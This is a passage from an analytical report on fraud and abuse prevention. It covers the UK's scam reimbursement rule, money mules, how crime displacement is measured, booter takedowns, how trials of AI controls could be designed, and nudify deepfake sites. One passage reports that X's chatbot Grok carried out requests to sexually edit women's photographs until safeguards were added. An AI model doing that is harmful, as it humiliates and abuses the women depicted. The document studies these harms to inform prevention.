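After the UK's new rule, scams made up about £116 of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments, the country's system for near-instant transfers. If fraudulent and honest payments were the same size, that would be one fraud for roughly every 8,600 honest payments. For a hold to be worthwhile, a bank would have to pick out a group of payments in which fraud was about 50 times as common as usual. First payments to newly opened accounts might meet that standard, but large payments to familiar suppliers probably would not.

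Frontier Economics found that the extra friction from banks' checks fell mainly on riskier transactions, including international and cryptocurrency payments, and that use of Faster Payments continued to grow. This is somewhat reassuring about the burden on most customers, but the average is a poor guide to the burden on a small charity that regularly pays new people abroad.

### Making banks pay

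The UK's reimbursement rule took effect in October 2024. It covers individuals, very small businesses and eligible charities, so many small associations should qualify. If the treasurer sends £2,000 to a mule, the association's bank normally has to refund it within five business days, though it may deduct up to £100. The mule's bank owes half of the refund. The maximum refund is £85,000. Banks can refuse claims from customers who were not careful enough, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to avoid the scam.

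Frontier Economics collected data from 23 payment firms and interviewed many of them. It compared scams from the first year of the rule with scams from the last nine months of 2023. Victims had had less time to notice the more recent scams, so it counted only scams reported within six months. After adjusting for seasonal variation, it found that monthly losses were about 21% lower under the rule, equivalent to £73 million a year.

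That total counts prevented losses, which are easy to confuse with refunds. The table separates prevented losses, refunds, and fraud that may have moved elsewhere.

| What changed | Estimate | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Losses prevented | £73 million a year | Fewer or smaller domestic scams, at least partly because of the rule |
| Extra refunds | £39 million a year | Banks paid a larger share of victims' losses: 65%, up from 54% |
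| Money recovered | 16% of the value of reimbursable claims | No figures from before the rule for comparison |
| Scams by international payment | £39 million a year more in 2025 than in 2023 | An unknown share may have moved there because of the rule |
| Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges | About £94 million a year more in 2025 than in 2023 | Mostly already included in the domestic total |
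| Firms' extra costs | £44–56 million a year | Mainly fraud prevention |

The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. However, the rate fell by between 52% and 94% at the five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their business, and by at most 23% at the five that had received the least. One would expect this pattern if the threat of paying half the losses made careless banks improve. Firms often do better after an unusually bad year anyway, but a fall this large would be hard to explain by chance alone.

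Interviews support the same explanation. One firm's chief executive ordered a review of its controls because of the new liability, and the firm then introduced new detection models, holds on risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money. It reported losses about half as large as it had forecast. But companies may exaggerate their response when they talk to an evaluator appointed by their regulator, and some had already been planning improvements.

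UK Finance's figures show authorised losses rising by 19% in 2025, which appears to contradict the fall. Frontier Economics explains that UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, which may be long after the payment. Investment scams take up to 18 months on average to report, so many of those in the 2025 total probably happened before the rule.

The delay explains investment fraud well but the newest figures less well. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that authorised losses rose by another 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, and that cases rose by 25%. About 69% of cases were purchase scams, which most victims presumably notice when the goods fail to arrive. The evaluation also found that the number of scam payments began to rise again in spring and summer 2025, mostly for small sums. Offenders may have adapted, or fraud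 may be growing fast enough to hide the rule's effect.

The rule's net financial benefit depends on how much fraud it displaced. The £73 million in prevented losses exceeds firms' extra costs by £17–29 million a year. Frontier Economics then added £18 million for prevented scams that victims had not yet reported, and subtracted the whole £39 million rise in international scams. The result was between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier still thinks the true figure is positive because fraud would probably have grown without the rule, which is plausible but unmeasured.

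### Who ends up with the money

Refunds cover most of what victims lose to eligible scams, but offenders still keep most of the money. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which introduced the rule, reports that victims recovered 88% of the money lost to eligible scams in the first 18 months. The evaluation's lower figure of 65% includes losses outside the rule. Banks recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims in the period the evaluation covered, so offenders or their helpers kept roughly 84%. Banks paid most of the difference between what victims got back and what was recovered from offenders.

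Recovery of stolen money seems similarly low elsewhere in Europe. The Payments Association (2026), an industry body, cites a report by two European Union authorities that puts fraudulent credit transfers at €2.5 billion and the losses from them at €2.2 billion. If both figures cover the same payments, only about an eighth of the money was recovered.

Refunds might also make customers careless, or tempt them to invent a scam. The evidence so far does not suggest that either has happened on a large scale. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not been careful enough, and 0.5% because the customer had made the scam up. Firms told the evaluators that carelessness was hard to prove, so the 3% figure may be too low. But only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule, and it is unlikely to have made the others less careful.

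After the rule, firms still refunded anywhere from 21% to 94% of their customers' authorised losses, although differences in record-keeping explain part of the gap. The association's treasurer may be just as careful as another victim and still recover less because of the association's bank or the route the payment took.

UK Finance argues that social media and phone companies should share the cost, because only banks have to compensate victims. Its members would pay less if they did, but it has a point. The reimbursement rule gives banks a reason to stop scam transfers, while a platform that carried the scammer's advertisement can keep the fee it charged.

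### Mules and false identities

The rule charges the receiving bank, which gives banks a new reason to look for mules. Many firms told Frontier Economics that they had improved their monitoring of incoming payments or bought tools to detect suspicious accounts. Fewer had strengthened controls on money moving on to a second mule. Efforts to make firms share data had stalled, and smaller firms doubted that the benefits would justify the cost.

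UK Finance reports that its intelligence unit recorded 12,438 mules disrupted in 2025. Banks confirmed 248,070 cases of authorised fraud that year, about 20 for each disrupted mule. Closing 12,438 accounts would affect only a small part of the trade if most mules still handled a single transfer, as Krebs found in America around 2010, but it could matter much more if each now handles dozens of payments. The count also doesn't measure how much money the accounts had already passed on.

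Offenders can take over an existing account or open one in a false name instead of recruiting a person for every account. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that organisations filed over 220,000 cases with Britain's National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026, more than in the first half of any earlier year. Account takeover and identity fraud drove the increase.

AI could make it easier to open accounts in false names. Many banks let customers apply on their phones with a photograph of an identity document and a selfie. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which both sell fraud detection, describe offenders using deepfakes to open accounts. They also describe "selfie injections", in which the offender feeds a fabricated image into the check in place of the camera's picture. They give no figure for how often these methods succeed.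 Criminals stole and forged identities long before deepfakes, so the record number of cases doesn't show how much AI contributed.

The possibility still matters because it would weaken the argument that mule accounts are a bottleneck. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the mule kept a tenth of the money. A gang that opened its own accounts would save that commission and avoid the risk of a mule panicking or talking to the police. Its capacity to cash out would depend on how many false applications got through.

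Banks could ask applicants to appear in person, but that would exclude some people who live far from a branch or find travel difficult. They can also monitor how an account is used after it opens. If an account receives £2,000 from a stranger and the holder tries to send it on within minutes, that looks suspicious even if the holder passed the selfie check.

A limit on transfers out of new accounts would give banks more time to recover stolen money. Suppose a new customer can send out only £500 a day for the first month. The gang then needs four days to move the association's £2,000 through one account. If the treasurer discovers the fraud after two days, the bank can still return £1,000. The gang could move the money in one day by dividing it between four accounts, but it would then need four times as many accounts. An honest customer who has just moved house might also hit the limit, so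 the bank would need a quick way to make exceptions, perhaps for rent.

Offenders may respond by using business accounts. Firms mention business accounts being used to receive stolen money in feedback collected by Open Banking (2026), which monitors fraud in payments that bank customers make through other companies' apps. Payments from strangers are one of the clearest signs of a mule, but they are normal for a business. The bank can still compare the payments with the business the customer described, as British phone networks must now do with sender names.

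### Accounts frozen by mistake

Better monitoring will also flag honest customers. Suppose a bank has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to mules. If its software flags 80% of the mules and 0.5% of everyone else, it will flag 800 mules and about 5,000 honest customers, so about six in seven of the people flagged will be innocent.

These numbers are invented, but the bank faces the same problem as a model's filter, because honest customers far outnumber mules. The harm to a wrongly flagged customer depends on what the bank does next. Holding one incoming payment for a few hours and asking about it is a nuisance, but closing the account may leave the customer unable to receive wages or pay rent, and other banks may be wary of someone who has just lost an account.

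The reimbursement rule encourages banks to close accounts too readily. A bank that misses a money mule may have to pay half of the victim's refund, but it pays nothing under the rule for closing an honest customer's account. Frontier Economics couldn't quantify the cost of making banking services harder to get, so its estimate of the rule's net benefit leaves out this harm. A fairer rule would at least require banks to report how many accounts they freeze and later restore, and to compensate people whose accounts they close without good reason.

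Some mules are also victims. A student may accept what looks like a job processing payments and learn the truth when the bank freezes the account. The industry's schools programme tries to reach such people before recruiters do, and has taught more than 33,000 pupils about the risks. The programme is cheap, but the number of pupils taught doesn't measure how many refused an offer they would otherwise have accepted.

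### Cryptocurrency and laundering services

Offenders do not need mules if the victim buys cryptocurrency for them. The victim opens an exchange account in their own name, pays in money from their bank and sends the coins to an address that the offender controls. A shortage of mule accounts does not limit this kind of fraud, so offenders could increase it just by using AI to hold more conversations with victims.

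Payment in cryptocurrency suits investment fraud particularly well, because the victim expects to buy an investment. A treasurer whose chair suddenly wants to pay a contractor in cryptocurrency has a strong reason to phone the chair and check, so the method is poorly suited to false payment requests.

Frontier Economics estimates that scam payments from personal accounts to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. It scaled these figures up from 13 firms that handle 56% of Faster Payments transactions, so they are approximate. The rise began well before the reimbursement rule, and cryptocurrency was becoming more popular anyway. Still, the rule gives offenders a reason to prefer this route. It generally doesn't cover payments to exchanges or transfers between a customer's own accounts, so banks have less to lose when they let such payments through.

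The bank and the exchange each see only part of the fraud. The bank sees a customer moving money to an exchange, which is usually legitimate. The exchange sees the customer buying coins and the address they are sent to. The exchange is the last company that can stop the payment before the offender controls the coins, so a delay on a new customer's first withdrawal would be useful there. A warning from the bank that the customer seemed to be following someone's instructions would help the exchange decide when to impose a delay.

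After a cryptocurrency payment, investigators may still be able to follow the coins, because most cryptocurrencies record every transfer publicly. But they can't reverse a transfer, and they can freeze the coins only when a company controls them, such as an exchange that holds them for a customer. A list of addresses linked to fraud helps exchanges recognise the coins on arrival. Offenders can easily move the coins to new addresses, though, so exchanges also have to trace where incoming coins have been.

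A gang can also pay specialists to move the money. Sellers on laundering marketplaces offer bank accounts or currency conversion for a share of the proceeds. Closing one marketplace may achieve no more than the complaints against spam pharmacies did, because its sellers can advertise elsewhere. Drawing on the campaign against counterfeit software, investigators could instead follow the same sellers to each new marketplace and report their accounts and addresses every time.

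The software sellers were easier to put out of business because they needed a bank in Visa's network to take card payments. A launderer who deals only in cryptocurrency doesn't need a bank. Most people who steal money eventually want to spend it in a national currency, though, and an exchange that pays out pounds or dollars needs a bank account. The bank could require the exchange to check where the cryptocurrency came from, and close the account if the exchange kept accepting stolen funds.

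## Measuring whether an intervention worked, and where offenders went instead

After Britain introduced its reimbursement rule, domestic scam losses fell but scams by international payment rose. The evaluators couldn't tell how much of the fraud had moved.

Criminologists have worked on this problem for decades, mostly with burglary, street robbery and drug markets.

### The ways crime can move

Guerette (2009) distinguishes five forms of displacement in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police. An offender can change the time, place, target or method of a crime, or switch to a different crime. If an offender switches to another AI model, that is only substitution. Guerette uses the term "replacement" for new offenders taking over from people the police have arrested.

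Some displacement does less harm than the original crime. A gang that switches from defrauding volunteer associations to defrauding large companies may steal just as much, but from victims who can better afford the loss. If it goes after pensioners' savings instead, the intervention has made things worse. Evaluators therefore have to look at who loses the money as well as how much they lose.

Crime may also fall where nobody applied the measure, an effect called diffusion of benefits. This can happen when offenders don't know where the measure stops or overestimate the extra effort it causes. For example, a gang that loses several mule accounts at one bank might avoid other banks that have changed nothing.

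*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures, which contained 574 checks for displacement or diffusion. It found signs of displacement in 26% of the checks and of diffusion in 27%. The table uses the breakdown in Guerette's guide, which leaves out two of the checks. The table's examples are added from the false payment request.

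| What changes | Example | Checks | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | The gang writes to associations in another country | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | It takes up romance fraud | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | It writes to small firms instead | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | It phones instead of sending emails | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | It sends its requests at another time of year | 31 | 36% | 16% |

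Only 13 of the studies had enough data to compare the crime that moved nearby with the reduction in the treated area. When crime moved in these studies, the increase nearby tended to be smaller than the reduction, so the measures were still worthwhile. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The geographical movement of a crime*, reached a similar conclusion about a series of British burglary schemes. Where burglary fell, it was more likely to fall in the surrounding area too than to move there.

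This is good evidence against the claim that crime always moves elsewhere, but the percentages are less precise than they look. Reviewers recorded whether the data were "consistent with" displacement, and many of the studies were too weak to establish it. Almost half of the checks covered only displacement to other places. Guerette also warns that offenders may switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

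### Why moving may be easier online

Offenders in these studies often had practical reasons not to move. Guerette points out that a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket when the local one improves its security. Offenders prefer places they know, they may lack the skills for another crime, and rival dealers may already control the next street.

Most of these obstacles are weaker on the internet. An offender can open an account with another email provider in minutes, without travelling, and can use a model to write in a language they do not know. Guerette also expects career criminals and people who offend for money to be more persistent than opportunists, and a gang that lives off false payment requests belongs to both groups.

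Offenders still face some obstacles to switching crimes. A gang may depend on a particular mule recruiter, and people who buy criminal services have to find a seller who won't cheat them. New identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, and researchers found no sign that offenders had moved to other likely crimes. That result is encouraging because cheque fraud, like the payment request, is committed for money and depends on a bank. But switching to another fraud took more work then.

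The 26% figure is therefore a poor forecast for AI-assisted fraud. Each evaluation has to measure displacement for itself.

### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced a simple way to do this, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). It needs crime counts from three settings: *A*, where the measure applies; *B*, a likely refuge for displaced offenders; and *C*, a comparison that the measure should not affect. With 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after,

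WDQ = (*B*<sub>1</sub>/*C*<sub>1</sub> − *B*<sub>0</sub>/*C*<sub>0</sub>) / (*A*<sub>1</sub>/*C*<sub>1</sub> − *A*<sub>0</sub>/*C*<sub>0</sub>).

Suppose some banks introduce a hold on suspicious payments, and fraud at those banks falls from 200 cases to 120. At the banks where offenders would probably go next, it rises from 100 to 110. In the comparison it stays at 1,000. Then

WDQ = (0.110 − 0.100) / (0.120 − 0.200) = 0.010 / −0.080 = −0.125.

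Eighty cases disappeared and 10 reappeared elsewhere, so displacement cancelled an eighth of the gain. A result of −1 would mean displacement had cancelled all of it, and a positive result would mean diffusion.

Dividing by *C* removes changes that affect everyone. If fraud in the comparison had risen from 1,000 to 1,100, the rise from 100 to 110 at the refuge banks would have matched the general increase, and the quotient would have been zero.

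Guerette's guide works through a real neighbourhood project in Lancashire. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 in the surrounding area, while they rose from 308 to 318 in the comparison area. The guide gives a quotient of 0.411, but these counts produce about 0.26. Diffusion to the surrounding area therefore added roughly a quarter to the gain in the target area, and the project prevented about 131 crimes in total.

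The quotient only makes sense if the measure worked in *A*. If fraud had risen in both *A* and *B* relative to the comparison, the quotient would be positive and look like diffusion. The result also depends on the choice of refuge. Ten extra cases are visible among 100 but not among 10,000, and online the refuge could be almost any bank or messaging service.

Chance also makes the quotient uncertain. If frauds occur independently, a count of about 100 can easily change by 25 from one period to the next by chance alone. In the worked example, the true change at the refuge banks could plausibly be anything from a fall of 18 to a rise of 38. The quotient would then lie between about 0.23 and −0.48, even if the other counts were exact. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a fair amount of diffusion to the loss of nearly half the gain through displacement.

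Wheeler (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, explains that confidence intervals can't be calculated for the quotient and offers a statistic based on differences instead. In the bank example, the difference would be a net fall of 70 cases. This is the better main figure to report because an evaluator can calculate its margin of error. When there is a clear gain, the quotient is still useful for describing how much of it was offset by crime moving elsewhere.

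### Closing sites that sell attacks

The best-measured interventions against online crime target denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites called booters sell these attacks to people with little technical skill, typically for $10–20 a month. Their customers include players who want to knock an opponent out of an online game.

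Researchers can count these attacks unusually well, and nobody has comparable counts for fraud. They run decoy servers that attackers try to use, and the decoys record the address of each victim. Many booters also display a running total of their attacks to impress customers.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019. They estimated how many attacks to expect from the long-term trend and the time of year, then looked for periods when attacks fell well below that level. They found five, and each followed a known event.

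| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A British court sentences a man over the vDOS booter (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, then the largest booter, and arrest its alleged administrators (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| An American court sentences one of the creators of the Mirai attack software (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
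| The FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three booter operators (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

Finding falls in attacks first and then looking for their causes is risky, because police and courts were so active in these years that a fall would often coincide with some intervention by chance. Differences between countries make it more convincing that interventions caused the falls. After the Webstresser operation, attacks fell significantly in the United States and several European countries, but not in Russia. In the Netherlands they rose by 146%, which the researchers attribute to revenge on the Dutch police who had led the operation.

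Arrests and sentences had no consistent effect. The fall after the Mirai sentence was large, but it varied between countries, and other events may have disrupted the market at the same time. Closing a single booter had a brief effect, while closing many at once, or closing the place where they advertised, had a longer one. The researchers could not tell whether the arrests in December 2018 added to the effect of the seizures.

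Some customers moved to other booters after the December 2018 operation closed two of the three largest. The third eventually held about 60% of the market, but small booters sometimes stopped working because too many new customers arrived at once. Switching can therefore be slow if the alternatives have little spare capacity.

Having to change how they pay can also put customers off. Collier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that, after PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to bitcoin. Even so, vDOS probably remained profitable.

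### Advertising to would-be offenders

Between December 2017 and June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. People in Britain saw them when they searched for booters, which are services that sell these attacks. Attacks on British targets had been rising throughout 2017, but Collier and colleagues found that they stopped rising during the campaign, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Attacks on British targets began rising again a few months after the advertisements ended.

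This was a promising result for a campaign that cost only a few thousand pounds. The researchers suggest that the campaign discouraged new customers, many of whom had thought booters were more or less legal. However, this was one campaign in one country, and something else may have changed in Britain at the same time.

Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) tested the idea more thoroughly in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*. They studied seven campaigns in six European countries in 2021 and 2022, and compared attacks there with attacks in six similar countries without campaigns. The results were mixed, and they concluded that the ads were not clearly effective in the short term.

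The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Later advertisements may have reached fewer new customers, or more people may already have known that the attacks were illegal. Both studies also counted attacks by the victim's country, while the advertisements reached people in the offender's country. In records from one booter, only 48% of the attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands, so even a successful Dutch campaign would have shown up only partly in Dutch figures.

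Counting clicks would have avoided the problem, but clicks don't measure whether anyone gave up an attack. The first Dutch campaign drew 4,457 clicks, which shows only that people noticed the advertisements.

### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

In December 2022, police forces tried again on a larger scale. The FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 of the 48 returned, half of them within 19 hours. Most used almost the same name, but their new addresses attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones.

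Attacks fell by only 20–40% and recovered within about six weeks, so the operation was much less successful than it appeared from those visits. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, had survived, and new small ones appeared. Some customers may also have turned to other kinds of attack. At least a quarter of visitors to seized sites tried more than one, so they already knew of alternatives.

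There were also signs of diffusion. A major directory of booters shut itself down after the seizures. Some operators whose sites the FBI had seized also gave up, and at least one of them offered the source code for sale.

The second wave, in May 2023, had much less effect. The police seized 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had already seized in December. All 11 came back, half of them within 42 hours, and attacks did not fall significantly. The first wave had probably driven out the least committed sellers, and the rest had learned to expect another wave. A single successful trial may therefore overstate what the same measure will achieve if repeated.

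Even the effect of the first wave is uncertain, because attacks can drop around Christmas anyway. Vu and colleagues used four data sources and a model that allowed for trends and the time of year. The table shows their model's estimates converted into percentages. "Unclear" means that chance could explain the change.

| Source | Christmas 2021, no seizures | After December 2022 seizures | After May 2023 seizures |
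|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy servers run from Cambridge | −37% | −39% | +27% (unclear) |
| AmpPot, another set of decoy servers | +24% (unclear) | −43% | −33% (unclear) |
| Alerts from the security company Netscout, for the type of attack booters most often sell | −18% | −16% | +3% (unclear) |
| Booters' own totals | −9% (unclear) | −13% | 0% (unclear) |

In two of the four sources, attacks fell about as much over the previous Christmas, when there were no seizures, as they did in 2022. The researchers still think the seizures had an effect, because all four sources showed a significant fall in 2022, but they treat the total fall as an upper limit on that effect. If they had used only one source, or had not compared the fall with the previous Christmas, they might have been much too confident.

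### What a trial of AI controls would have to count

For AI-assisted fraud, the main outcome should be the money victims lose, with the number of victims alongside it. No single organisation can measure both and also see how the offender worked. For the false payment request, organisations could divide the counting as follows.

| Who | What they count | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Accounts closed for suspected fraud; days from first misuse to closure; banned users who return; honest users blocked by mistake | Whether anyone sent the message or paid |
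| Bank | Fraudulent payments and their value; money recovered; where the money went; honest payments delayed and accounts wrongly frozen | Whether AI wrote the message |
| Police | Reports, including failed attempts; how offenders made contact; losses outside the banks; prices of mule accounts and verified AI accounts | Victims who never report |

Banks should count each fraud by the date of the payment and allow the same number of months after every payment for fraud to come to light, as the evaluation of the reimbursement rule did.

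Someone also has to connect banks' fraud records with AI companies' records. With the victim's permission, a bank could send the fraudulent email to AI companies, which could search their records for the text. The matches would give a minimum count of frauds involving their models. The search would miss messages that the offender had reworded or written with an open-weight model, and it would work only while the companies kept the conversations.

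Police reports should include all false payment requests, not just the few that victims attribute to AI.

### Introducing a measure in stages

A staggered rollout provides the comparison group that the reimbursement rule lacked. Suppose banks plan to hold suspicious first payments. They could form four groups, draw lots for the order and start one group every six months. The groups still waiting would serve as a comparison for those that had started. Every bank would have the measure within two years, and the spread of start dates would keep one unusual Christmas from determining the result.

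But offenders are also likely to move to the banks that are still waiting to introduce the hold. Suppose two groups of banks each receive 100 fraudulent payments a month. The first group introduces the hold and its total falls to 60, but the other 40 payments move to the second group, whose total rises to 140. Fraud at the first group is now 57% lower than at the second, so someone comparing only the two groups would conclude that the hold had greatly reduced fraud, even though the overall total is still 200.

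The evaluators therefore need a comparison group that displaced offenders are unlikely to reach, perhaps banks in a country where the gangs have no mule accounts. They should also track fraud as more groups of banks start the hold. If offenders are moving, fraud should rise fastest at the last banks without the hold. When those banks join, total fraud should finally fall, unless offenders turn to cryptocurrency or international payments. The banks should count fraud through those routes from the beginning.

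An AI company can't randomise by bank. It could randomise individual accounts, but an offender who met the stricter rules could open another account and get the looser ones. It would do better to introduce a control country by country, based on where the intended victims are. The offender's location would be a poor guide, since the Cambodian network that OpenAI disrupted was writing to Indonesians. Several companies should introduce the control in each country at the same time, or the trial will mostly measure how easily offenders switch companies.

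Companies often introduce new features gradually, so they could choose at random who gets a new safeguard first. Delaying a safeguard to run a trial is hard to defend if it is already known to work, but nobody yet knows whether most of these measures do.

### How many cases a trial needs

Small effects are hard to detect. In the earlier invented example, a refusal policy prevented 5% of the fraud and a cash-out control prevented 35%. If frauds occur independently, a 35% difference between two equal groups becomes distinguishable from chance at about 60 frauds in each group, and a 5% difference at about 3,000.

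If a fifth of the frauds involve AI, a refusal policy that prevents 5% of those will reduce the total by 1%. Detecting that reduction would require about 77,000 frauds in each group. The two groups together would include more than half as many cases as the authorised frauds that British banks confirmed in 2025, and false payment requests are only a small part of those. Real trials would need even more, because one gang can produce hundreds of cases.

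Refusals may have no visible effect on loss figures even when they prevent some fraud. A trial could instead measure an earlier effect, for example by asking police to count failed fraud attempts, since these are more common than losses. But a fall in attempts only matters if those attempts would have led to losses, and they may not have if mule accounts were scarce.

### Signs that a measure is failing

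The clearest warning sign that an intervention may not be working is a rise in bans with no change in losses. The banned users may be coming back, or their accounts may never have contributed much to the fraud. Attempts may also have been growing while the bans kept losses level, so the trial needs a comparison group. Measuring how many banned users return, and how quickly, would help distinguish these explanations.

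A fall in the number of frauds can be misleading if total losses stay the same, because a gang short of mule accounts may stop targeting the victims it would take the least money from.

Early success can fade. The effects on booters lasted between three and 13 weeks, so a trial that stopped after a month might miss the decline. A trial should run for at least a year after the last group starts, and the evaluators should publish in advance what result would make them abandon the measure. They should include a limit on harm to honest users, because a bank can always reduce fraud by freezing more accounts.

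Prices on criminal markets may give the first indication of whether an intervention worked. If verified AI accounts still cost £100 after months of bans, offenders are replacing them easily. If the price rises to £300 while victims' losses stay the same, the bans have raised the gangs' costs, but not yet enough to stop them.

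## Harms with a different script: sexual deepfakes, network intrusions and mass-casualty weapons

Measures that apply after a model has written the false payment request looked more promising than refusals, because email providers, the treasurer and banks can still stop the fraud. Other harms lack some of these later opportunities to intervene. Someone who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate doesn't need a money mule, a spy who copies a ministry's emails doesn't need to cash anything out, and nobody can reverse a deliberate epidemic.

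### Apps that make sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake sexual image or video of a real person who has not consented to it. People often make them with "nudify" websites, which turn an ordinary photograph into a nude one within minutes. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, identified 181 websites that could do this. Together they averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. This figure overstates the amount of abuse, because the study included general image editors with poor safeguards and probably counted each person once for every site they visited.

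The user's part of the script is short. They find a tool, upload a photograph, perhaps pay about a dollar, and keep or share the resulting picture. Once other people have copied it, nobody can reliably get it back.

The people who run the websites have a longer script, like that of the spam shops. They need hosting, advertising, a way for customers to log in and a way to take payments. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, an investigation of 85 such sites, found that Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. Customers could log in to 53 of the sites with a Google account.

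As with the spammers' domain names, a supplier's large share does not make it a bottleneck. A site that loses its Google login can ask customers for an email address and a password. The sites have also found several alternatives for payment, which looks harder to replace. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 of the sites closely and found that card payments went through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes the sites harder for card companies to identify. At least four sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that customers buy through Apple's or Google's app store.

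One site with more than a million visits a month also recruited people to take payments through their personal accounts, advertising earnings of $1,000–5,000 a month. These recruits act much like money mules, so a bank that monitors accounts for mules might find them too.

Suppliers can also make the sites harder to find. In the three months to February 2026, about 52% of visits to the ten most popular sites came from people who went straight to the address. Search engines, advertisements, social media and links from other websites accounted for about 47%. Blocking all of these routes would not immediately affect direct visitors, although most of them must have first heard of the site somewhere.

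Banning the people who promote the apps may achieve little. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) studied 17,386 users of six Reddit communities devoted to AI-generated sexual material. Of these, 1,543 mentioned a commercial nudify app, and two-thirds of those also posted a referral link, which typically earns the promoter a commission. But the average promoter posted such links only 2.4 times, so many would have stopped before a moderator noticed them. Blocking the commissions would affect all of an app's promoters at once.

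App stores have shown they can act against nudify apps. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found these apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but the same searches no longer found them in June. The institute did not measure whether users switched to websites. Meta had promised to act against advertisements for nudify tools, but Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 25,000 such advertisements on Meta's platforms in 2025. Visits to ten leading nudify sites rose by 4% in the six months to October.

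### What happened when suppliers withdrew

In February 2018, Reddit banned a community of more than 90,000 people who shared sexual deepfakes. Many of them moved to a site called MrDeepfakes (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026). MrDeepfakes closed in May 2025, after a company permanently withdrew an essential service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish such images.

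Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened next on three other sites. They counted weekly posts, requests and new contributors from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate the level expected otherwise, they combined figures for other kinds of pornography on the same site, in a mixture that had followed the deepfake trend before May. Deepfake activity stayed at or above the expected level on all three sites, and the increases lasted.

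The researchers conclude that the closure and the new law mainly moved the activity elsewhere. That is probably true of many users, but the study can't show how much of the activity moved. The researchers did not subtract the posts that disappeared with MrDeepfakes, so total posts could have fallen even while the other three sites grew. Activity on one of those sites was already rising before the closure. Better AI tools could also explain some of the growth, because they would increase the number of deepfakes without affecting most other pornography.

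MrDeepfakes may also have been too small for its closure to matter much. One of the three surviving sites had about twice as many posts in its deepfake section as MrDeepfakes had in total.

Pressure on a site that distributes models had similarly mixed results. Civitai, where people share image models, turned to cryptocurrency after a mainstream payment company withdrew. It later banned deepfakes of real people, and about 5,000 deepfake models then moved to Hugging Face, according to investigations cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). The move at least put the models on the site of a mainstream company that has much to lose and could remove them.

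American authorities have also sued operators of nudify apps. A court can close a site if it can reach the people behind it, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that operators often spread their businesses across countries, which helps them avoid enforcement. Lawsuits may therefore work better against suppliers and operators with assets in the country where the victim sues.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a process for this, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's data end before the duty applied. The removal rule should help victims whose pictures appear on large social media platforms. But the victim has to find the picture first, and by then other people may have saved it.

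### Refusing to undress someone

Requests for sexual deepfakes are easier to recognize and refuse than requests for help with fraud, because the request usually reveals the harm. Few people have a good reason to ask a model to undress a stranger in a photograph, so a developer can refuse such requests strictly without inconveniencing many honest users.

Users of the social media platform X replied to women's photographs by asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to edit them in sexual and humiliating ways. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Grok's developer, xAI, restricted image generation to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards against undressing on 14 January. Grok then appeared to stop complying, and such requests fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000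 in March.

Most of the requests came before 12 January, so the decline seems to have begun before the second change. Fading news coverage may also have contributed, and some users may have gone to a nudify site instead. Even if they did, the refusals helped, because Grok had been posting the pictures directly under the victim's photograph, where her friends and colleagues would see them. Someone who uses another tool has to post the picture separately, which gives X another chance to block it.

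### When the tool runs on the user's own computer

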